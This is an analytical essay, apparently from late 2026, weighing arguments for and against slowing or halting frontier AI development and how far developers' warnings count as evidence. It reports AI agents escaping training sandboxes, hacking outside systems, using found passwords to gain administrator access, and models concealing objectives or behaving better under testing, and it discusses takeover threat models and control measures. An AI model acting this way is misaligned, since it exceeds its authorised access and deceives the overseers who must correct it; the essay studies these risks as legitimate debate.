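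Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers may not get a second chance after a first failure. Engineers made aircraft safe largely by investigating crashes, grounding fleets and changing designs. If a superintelligent system took control, nobody would be in a position to investigate and correct the failure. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but those systems could not win a conflict with humanity. The safety methods would have to work the first time developers applied them to a system that could win one.

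Häggström doubts that testing before release can make that first time safe, since no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. Because models may behave better during tests, testers can trust their results only if they know that the model will not deceive them. They also have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe. He compares this to the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but in their 1946 report they still called further work "highly desirable". In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a similar caveat, saying that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and that more research was needed.

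The obvious reply to the argument that there will be no second try is that failures will probably start small and grow, giving people many chances to learn. The attack on Hugging Face was one such chance, and OpenAI regained control. But the example shows how late people may notice. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents had begun breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and that the company did not disclose it until the end of July. If AI research speeds up as much as Christiano fears, a two-month delay could cover several generations of models. The argument is therefore strongest if progress is sudden, because gradual progress would let developers learn much more from small failures.

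### Why one careful company is not enough

Suppose five companies each run a 3% risk of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 14%. If one company halves its own risk, the total falls only to about 13%, and if that company closes down, it falls to about 11.5%. If all five halve their risks, the total falls to about 7%. These numbers are invented, but they show why advocates of a halt want a rule that binds everyone. A careful company does even less good if its rivals respond to its success by hurrying.

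Häggström thinks the history of the industry fits this pattern. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but did not trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI in turn did not trust OpenAI. Each group had a reason to think the world would be safer if its own company led, and each added another competitor.

Christiano said in a lecture in Toronto in November that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). Supporters of pacing can accept that claim, but they disagree with supporters of a halt about what the extra time would achieve. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. Those who want a halt reply that nobody knows how long it will take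 to find a reliable method, so development should resume only when researchers have found one. They still have to explain what would stop rivals who refused to join.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

Calls for a halt have changed considerably since the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which proposed a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. No major developer stopped. Amodei thought the pause came too early to be useful, while Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

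In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no date, and it leaves developers free to build other kinds of AI.

In early September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, brought the US Congress a proposal to ban AI models capable of surpassing human cognition, Common Dreams reported. After Coxon's posts, Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation that would also pause AI development.

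A ban on superintelligence alone has a practical weakness, because developers cannot say in advance which training run will produce it. Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance that it would arrive within a year unless the industry slowed down. A law that took effect only once a system had become superintelligent would be too late, so legislators would have to forbid something they could measure earlier, such as training above a certain size or AI doing AI research without supervision. Such a ban would be closer to the broader pause Sanders promised and would restrict more than its name suggests.

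### Did anyone agree to this?

Advocates of a halt also argue that developers have no right to take the risk, even if they are sincere and might succeed. In Häggström's analogy, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You refuse. A developer that releases a much more powerful model takes a similar gamble with eight billion people, without asking them.

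Häggström admits that the cases differ. The taxi passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has reliable odds for AI, and AI might bring far greater benefits than five minutes saved. He thinks the differences on balance call for even more restraint from the developer. But a larger benefit is a reason to accept more risk. If one of the passengers were dying and the hospital lay across the bridge, the family might well tell the driver to jump. People accept surgery with a 1% risk of death when the alternative is worse. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reasoning in this way, would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from advanced AI because it might save humanity from other threats. Aaronson calls the highest risk a person would accept that person's "Faust parameter".

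Even someone who shares Aaronson's tolerance could not apply it separately to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The limit has to cover the total risk over the whole course of development, which no single company controls.

Societies impose some risks on people who never agreed to them. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one in 7,000, and many of them are pedestrians. But roads are useful to almost everyone, governments regulate them, and voters can change the rules if deaths rise. *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers*, an article on self-driving cars, lists informed consent and voluntary acceptance among the factors that make a technological risk acceptable. The risk from AI largely lacks both, and after an existential catastrophe no voters could correct the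 mistake.

The size of the risk matters even more. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade exceeds 10%, the average person faces a risk of about 1% a year, some 70 times the risk of dying on the roads. If the chance over the decade were one in a million, roads would be more than a thousand times as dangerous, and the argument from consent would be much weaker. That argument therefore depends on an estimate of the danger. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that it is small before they release anything.

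In medicine, informed consent means that a patient may refuse, but if each of eight billion people had a veto, no large project would ever go ahead. A halt would also affect people without their consent, including patients who might have lived to see a cure. Exposing people to a new danger is arguably worse than failing to bring them a benefit, but those patients may not find this persuasive. Häggström accepts that individual consent does not work at this scale. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, which he did not see happening in 2025.

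Surveys give some idea of how such a vote might go. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September, cited in a comparison by Our World in Data, found 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These majorities make it hard to claim that the American public has agreed to the present pace. They do not show that the public wants a ban, because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could be satisfied by pacing. Some respondents may also have been thinking of jobs, power bills and data centres, which Axios noted were already turning Americans against AI before extinction became a mainstream subject. The other 95% of humanity would bear the same risk but cannot vote in American elections.

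### Leave, or stay and argue?

If the companies are doing something impermissible, their employees have to decide whether to keep helping. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make today's models possible, addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had long played down the danger himself. He had believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved, and had assumed that others would fix any problem in time. He suspects that people inside the companies can fool themselves in the same way. In September he had told the UN Security Council that the companies acknowledge catastrophic risks and offer "no convincing technical solutions".

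The usual objection to resigning is that if worried employees leave, a company will have only unworried ones. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether everyone would have been better off if Coxon had stayed and helped Anthropic deal with the dangers. This objection applies more strongly to Bengio's appeal than to Coxon's decision. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his departure left Anthropic with less labour for making models more capable. Bengio is asking the safety staff to leave, and they are the people who find the faults and can object to a release.

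Christiano chose to join OpenAI's board, arguing that the company could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He sits on the board's safety committee, which, under an agreement with California's attorney general, can halt the release of a model. In the discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, before any release. Another, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that association with the company had led safety researchers to behave with less integrity, and expected Christiano to become less willing to speak plainly about AI companies. Christiano confirmed in the same discussion that when he left OpenAI in 2021 he signed its standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and that he had never discussed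 this publicly.

Joining the board does not seem to have silenced him in his first months there. In November he spoke more starkly than in September, and he publicly asked OpenAI and its rivals to stop part of their work. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether he has changed anything inside OpenAI.

Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than earlier ones. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post reached about six million views. paddo attributes the difference to the replies from Hubinger, Marks and others who still worked at the companies and could confirm what Coxon said. If that is right, the warning's reach depended on both someone free to leave and colleagues who had stayed. A company can replace one researcher who quits, but employees may have more power together. Christiano thinks that if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic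 agreed on a pause, it would be reasonably likely to happen.

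## The case that the danger is overstated or misplaced

Many well-informed people disagree with the supporters of pacing and of a halt, who both think AI companies may soon build a system nobody can control. Some expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to manage it. Others think present methods cannot produce such a system, or that focusing on the danger distracts from harm AI is already doing. The Trump administration also says the alarm helps China.

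### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the most detailed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies because both transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their point is not "nothing to see here, move along", since normal technologies can still be important and have effects nobody foresaw.

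"AI as Normal Technology" expects slow change because a new method has to pass through several stages before it affects many people. Researchers invent it, companies build products with it, and organisations then learn to use the products. A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up the later stages much. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them practise at that rate. Adoption can be slow too. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they had redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Nearly 40 years passed after Edison's first central power station before electricity showed up clearly in productivity statistics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at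 most 3.5% of working hours.

Slow adoption would not by itself prevent a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, meaning the ability to change the world around it. They would therefore concentrate on keeping power from AI, whereas people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that it would get power whatever anyone did, and so concentrate on giving it good goals. An organisation can give an agent only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most organisations to do this out of self-interest. If a robot robbed a shop because it had been told to fetch paperclips quickly, for example, nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

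*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published this November, updates Kapoor and Narayanan's position and announces a new research organisation. The three now say plainly that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want to measure how close AI is to recursive self-improvement. But they still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster but clinical trials would still take years, so anyone who wants the cures should be working on how to test drugs faster. Amodei's hopes for medicine depend on those trials as well as on better models.

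They also doubt that AI research will soon be automated. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. In a note on Anthropic's figures about automation, Narayanan compares AI research with software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to surge once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and they deliver somewhat faster but still need engineers. He expects something similar in research because people will still do the work that is too vague to delegate as a task.

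Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, but he accepts that AI could remove it. He writes that the balance could break if AI built its own successors in a closed loop, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than computing power. Amodei's proposed speed limit targets the same process. Narayanan, one of the leading sceptics, and Amodei, the head of Anthropic, therefore want to regulate the same step, though they disagree about how near it is.

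The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* imagines runaway progress, thinks all of this concerns the wrong adopters. According to its *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, the boldest users set the pace and the cautious ones follow. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, but doctors simply began asking ChatGPT about their patients. In one study, 76% of the doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The *AI 2027* scenario also depends on only a few adopters, chiefly the AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company can use its newest model for AI research without anyone's permission.

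Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks arise mainly when organisations deploy AI, so the speed at which developers improve it matters less. Events in 2026 count against this argument. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that agents at leading companies escaped from training sandboxes, the sealed-off computer systems meant to contain them, and hacked into outside websites. This did not depend on any customer adopting the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a system having to behave well in less important work before it gets access to important work, which offers little protection while a developer is still training and testing it. The damage was small, so the incidents do not refute the whole view, but they do show that slow adoption cannot be the main protection. The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, which is a large omission.

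### Resilience or limits on development

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A thief might use AI to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The model cannot distinguish the thief from a marketing department, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss the thief. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against such messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. To guard against engineered diseases, Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials.

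A formula from risk analysis makes the choice clearer. As Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, explains, analysts can treat risk as a product:

R = H × E × V

Risk is the product of H, the probability of a hazard, E, the value of what is exposed to it, and V, how vulnerable those people or things are. Limits on development are meant to lower H, and resilience lowers V. Halving either one halves the risk. Resilience is attractive because it also helps against hazards unrelated to AI. It fails if the hazard is a system capable enough to get around any defence, because V then stays close to 1 however much a government spends.

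The AI Futures Project considers controls like Narayanan and Kapoor's useful while AI is near human level, but thinks alignment has to take over after that. It draws an analogy with computer security, where a good password will stop ordinary criminals but not the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies know that no barrier is perfect, so they also try to make sure their own people are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI should be compared with people who have AI of their own. They do not expect any system to be much more capable than people working with AI tools, except where speed is decisive. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, defenders can keep up by using AI themselves.

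The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues against limits on AI because it is so hard to keep AI from spreading. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no such physical bottleneck, and according to the paper, models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government determined to contain dangerous capabilities would have to license models, restrict the downloadable ones and perhaps control where researchers may work. A cheaper training method could then defeat these controls and catch society unprepared. Concentrating AI in a few companies also means that a flaw in one model affects everyone who depends on it. The paper cites the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which went as far as investigating a programmer for releasing it. The government later gave up, and encryption now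 protects online banking.

They concede that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They also concede that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate for years, which the US federal government is not known for doing well.

Much of this argument is about keeping AI in few hands, so it has less force against pacing, which slows development of the best models for everyone who takes part. Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A hospital that needs a year to repair its computer systems would benefit if the best models improved more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more directly with the developers over open models, which anyone can download. They would cautiously promote these models to spread power more widely, though they admit that this might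 make a superintelligence harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates like Hubinger's 10%. An insurer has records of past car accidents and a poker player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has anything comparable for AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. Astronomers once gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations all but ruled out an impact. Until research resolves the uncertainty about AI in a similar way, they think, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that others can reasonably reject.

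The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters have no firm basis for estimating the probability of nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for such a war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. A global coronavirus pandemic was also speculative in early March 2020, and governments that waited for proof acted late. The asteroid is a better guide than either side's conclusion, because astronomers kept watching it rather than treating the 2% as zero. This kind of uncertainty supports more measurement and cheap precautions, and Narayanan and Kapoor want both, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Their argument does rule out expensive or coercive policy based only on somebody's personal estimate.

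### Doubts about present methods

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, and he is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about the danger from advanced AI. LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, called Amodei "deluded" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

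Yann LeCun's technical claim is more limited than his tone suggests. At an event in Seoul in October, covered by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, he said that outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated. It depends on what it learned in training and does not understand the physical world well enough. Robots that could do things they were never trained to do would need a completely new kind of system, one that takes in its surroundings and predicts what comes next. He also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. These claims imply that today's methods will not produce a machine capable of taking over, but not that machines could never be dangerous.

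The results of 2026 only partly fit LeCun's claim. AI could not have replayed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed, but LeCun makes an exception for mathematics. That exception applies less easily to the electronic devices that Anthropic's newest model designed, or to its results on black holes, though theoretical physics is close to mathematics. The agents' rejected research papers and the AI-designed tests that METR's staff did not find useful support his claim. "Replaying" understates what AI now does, but LeCun is right that it performs much worse where no computer can check the answer.

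His exceptions, mathematics and software, matter more than his rule because they are what an agent would need to break into computers, copy itself to new ones or improve the program that trains its successor. None of that requires a capable robot. His argument is more persuasive against extinction than against a catastrophe in computer networks, because an AI that destroyed human society would still need people or machines to run the power stations. The AI Futures Project also expects gradual progress, but replies that progress can be continuous and still dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

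LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with runaway agents. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Poor security contributed, but the agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. LeCun's description is accurate only if what they were asked to do includes anything their training happened to reward, and acting on whatever training rewarded is close to what Pachocki means by misalignment. The leading companies' failure to contain their current agents is also not very reassuring, since later ones will be better at breaking out.

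In Seoul, LeCun said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. But regulators enforce the standards for jets, and Amodei wants similar rules for AI, so the comparison gives LeCun a reason to support at least part of what he dismisses.

Other AI veterans are also unpersuaded, including Jerry Kaplan, whom Lehmann (2026) interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that someone would still have to explain how a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would kill every human being. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He found that part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak, and he thinks people who predict extinction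 know very little about war.

People who fear superintelligence often answer that you can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat you. That is a fair point about losing, but killing everyone is a different task from defeating humanity, and a system that had won might have no reason to track down the last survivors. Marcus gives good grounds for a lower estimate of the risk of extinction, but he offers less argument against a permanent takeover that leaves people alive, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

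### Harms that already exist

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that already exist. AI systems in military technology "are already used to kill people", she told the Associated Press in a report carried by ABC News. She thinks Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than warfare, mass surveillance, hacking incidents or the environmental impact of data centres. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* likewise describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else.

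In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to the term itself. She argues that it was a marketing device from the start, because the researchers who coined it in a 1955 grant proposal needed one label for several unrelated problems. It now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, or purport to tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. Grouping them, she argues, makes it seem that a single technology can do everything, and audiences fill in the rest from science fiction. Benthall similarly argues that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard in a claim about human extinction, and that more mundane losses are far more likely.

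This is a fair criticism of much public discussion, but one can describe the danger without using the word. For example, language models that can use tools have already broken into computers that nobody told them to attack. And in Benthall's own formula, likelihood is only one part of risk, so a less likely harm can be the greater risk if many more people are exposed to it.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worrying about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

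That is good evidence about the public's worries, but it bears less on Shoker's complaint, which concerns what companies and officials choose to work on. It is harder for a legislature to pass laws on two problems than for a person to worry about both. A government could adopt the whole testing scheme that Amodei proposed in June and still put no limit on how armies use AI to choose targets or how police use it to watch people.

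In other cases the two concerns support each other. Hacking by runaway agents is one of Shoker's concerns and also one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down. Incident reports, protected whistleblowers and independent audits would help with both. The policies conflict mainly where one side wants to concentrate control over AI and the other wants to disperse it.

Some critics of the industry still take the danger seriously. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) write in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the companies' motives may be self-serving, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) makes a similar argument against left-wing critics who treat AI as something to hate, mock and ignore all at once. If AI could affect billions of livelihoods, Kagan-Kans argues, it is the kind of threat the left would normally care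 about, and by staying out of the debate the left leaves it to the right.

### China and growth

President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, ABC News reported in September. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A Pentagon official called Coxon's warning a doom loop, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). These attacks include some claims that one can check: that the alarm is fake, and that slowing down would help China and hurt the American economy.

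The first claim, that the danger is a hoax, is weak. Turing gave his warning in 1951, when China had no computers. There is also evidence that the developers' fears are sincere, even if they are mistaken. Benthall, who finds the whole debate exasperating, notes that such fears helped motivate many founders of the AI companies. Marcus regards the end-of-the-world scenarios as absurd, but he sees good reason to think that at least some companies really believe in them.

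The claim about China is stronger. Amodei accepts that slowing down alone would use up the American lead. But a warning can be useful to a rival and still be true. If a system could escape control, building it first would not help the winner much. Narayanan and Kapoor also question how far the arms-race comparison applies outside the military. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, because a country with unsafe reactors mostly endangered itself. They add that a country's power depends heavily on how well it spreads a technology through its economy, and having the most advanced model does not by itself achieve that.

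AI has been a major driver of recent growth in the United States, so slowing its development would probably have an economic cost, though it is hard to say how much. Existing models would stay on sale, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, most of the gains from those models are still to come. But investors are paying for data centres partly because they expect better models, and they could quickly cut their spending if those models were delayed.

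Even a large cost might be worth paying. American output is roughly $31 trillion a year, and US agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million, so a slowdown that cost 1% of a year's output would be worth it if it saved about 24,000 American lives. Cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 14,000 would save that many on average. If the same loss recurred every year for 20 years, the reduction would have to be about one in 700. Someone who puts the danger at one in a million can therefore oppose the slowdown on economic grounds alone, but someone who puts it at 1% would also have to think that slowing down would hardly reduce it.

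The administration has acted less dismissively than it has spoken. It already tests some companies' models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency that dates from the Biden presidency.

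## Whether the developers' warnings count as evidence

A company's warning about its own product is hard to weigh as evidence because the company knows more about the product than anyone else but also has more to gain or lose from what people believe about it. The warning's value also depends on whether the company is reporting something it has seen or predicting something nobody has seen.

### What developers know and what nobody knows

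Developers work with models for months before the public can use them, and they hold the records of what went wrong in that time. Outsiders often learn of incidents late, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke loose. In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own in its IPO prospectus. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking skills. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight.

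Such a report is strong evidence that the incident happened. A company about to sell shares has little reason to invent a break-in by its own product, and investigators could check the account against computer logs and with the organisations affected. Anthropic's more reassuring comment about the models' goals deserves less trust, because it is an interpretation that suits the company.

No one knows future systems as well as developers know their current ones. Developers have watched several generations of models improve, so their guesses about the next one are better informed than most people's. But they have never seen a superintelligent system, and they may understand their next models less well than their current ones. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline", because the models have become better at getting around some safety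 techniques, including by concealing their objectives (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Anthropic safety researcher Samuel Marks said that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to The Washington Times (2026). Inside information may make people more worried, since senior staff probably see more of the unreleased models. But the most worried people may also have joined earliest and risen furthest, because the company was founded by people who feared AI. In that case, their concern came before the inside information.

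### Who gains from a warning

A company that warns its product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, observes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, is more critical. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while paying too little attention to harm from existing chatbots.

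The companies' share sales give them another possible motive for issuing warnings. In a September report carried by ABC News, the Associated Press asked what AI companies stood to gain from them. It pointed to political goals before the midterm elections and to the money that companies and investors could make from stock market listings. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

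Warnings of extinction may not raise a share price. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and included a mock risk factor for the companies' lawyers. The real prospectus, about six weeks later, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay found that 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

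These pages are weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than they seem. American law requires companies to tell investors about the risks they face, and a company that leaves one out can expect lawsuits if the harm occurs. Lawyers therefore have a reason to list everything that "could" happen. But investors can also sue over false statements, which makes the specific claims about past events, such as the four break-ins, more credible.

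Critics also suspect the companies of wanting rules that would burden smaller rivals. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry's rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. For example, a company with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford a $20 million safety test, but a start-up with $10 million could not. Amodei's proposal from June mostly avoids this problem because it covers only the largest models, though it could still help Anthropic against a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up.

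The complaints about Anthropic's lobbying only partly fit this suspicion. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that the company tried to weaken or kill strong safety rules in the European Union, California and New York, including protections for whistleblowers and powers to act before harm occurs. If Anthropic were exaggerating the danger to burden its rivals, we would expect it to favour strict rules. The critic describes a company that wants to keep its freedom of action, and such a company might be sincere about the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company has been calling for regulation for several years.

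Developers also take political and legal risks by issuing warnings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Trump mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel", and that Anthropic told investors its positions on AI could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The company added that it expected to keep speaking out. Not all of its trouble with Washington comes from its warnings, since its dispute with the Pentagon began over limits on military use of its models. The legal risk is that if an AI system harms someone, the victim's lawyers can quote the developer's warnings to show that it foresaw the danger. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies are already facing lawsuits over loss of control.

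Other people who sell AI have reassured the public. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. If predicting disaster were an easy way to sell AI, more sellers would probably do it. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had become a large business, he told an interviewer that he did not expect extinction. The business seems to have made him more reassuring, at least for a time. But because his fear predates OpenAI, it did not originally come from anything he had seen there.

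Darren Jones, a British politician, thinks the developers' motives make no difference to policy. In a letter quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he wrote that the debate ranges from fears about the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype", and that "either way, governments must now step in". He wants an international treaty on superintelligence. If the warnings were only hype, though, the right response would be to protect investors from misleading claims, which would not require a treaty.

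### People who gave something up

Testimony is more convincing when giving it harms the witness's own interests. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’* lists 11 signers from OpenAI, six of them anonymous, and two from Google DeepMind. The signers warned of dangers ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction.

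The signers argued mainly that AI companies know how well their protective measures work and how serious the various risks are, but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so outsiders cannot rely on them to share what they know. Employees could share it instead, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws offer little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signers was legal. OpenAI replied that it agreed that regulation was needed, that it had a record of holding technology back until safeguards were ready, and that staff could use an anonymous hotline.

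One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, even though refusing put shares he had already earned at risk. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic two months before the company went public. He said the industry's fear was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives who speak carefully to the press express more fear in private. If he is right, the executives' public warnings understate their fear.

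These people clearly believe what they say, but their sacrifices do not make them right. They are also not a random sample of their colleagues. The largest AI companies employ thousands of people, so a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small. Resigning in public can also bring attention and a new career. Still, the claim that the companies invented the danger to sell shares does not explain why people give up their shares.

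The signers complain about confidentiality, and if other employees risk money by speaking, their silence shows little about whether they are worried. The same forum post repeats an allegation that Anthropic's severance agreements once contained concealed clauses against criticising the company, and that Anthropic backed off only after the public had criticised OpenAI for something similar.

### How far a warning should change someone's mind

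Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to put these considerations together. Take someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger from advanced AI is serious. Suppose developers would issue warnings with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious and 0.6 if it were not. Once the warnings arrive, the chance that the danger is serious becomes

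(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7%

The warnings hardly change the probability that the danger is serious, because developers would probably have issued them even if it were not. But if developers had only a 0.2 probability of warning when the danger was not serious, the same calculation would give 0.045 / 0.235, or about 19%.

So the answer depends heavily on how likely developers would be to warn about a danger that did not exist. Both self-interest and honest conviction could make them more likely to do so. People who feared AI founded several of these companies and hired others who felt the same, and they might sincerely warn of danger whatever their models did. Proof of their sincerity would therefore not justify using 0.2. That would require some sign that they would have worried less if the evidence had been reassuring. Amodei offers a little of this, since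 he did not ask for a slowdown until he could cite particular events, although he himself judged that those events were sufficient evidence.

The example also assumes that developers can tell whether the danger is serious. If they cannot, they are equally likely to warn whether or not it is, and even an honest warning should leave the 5% unchanged. This matters most for predictions about future systems, which nobody has observed.

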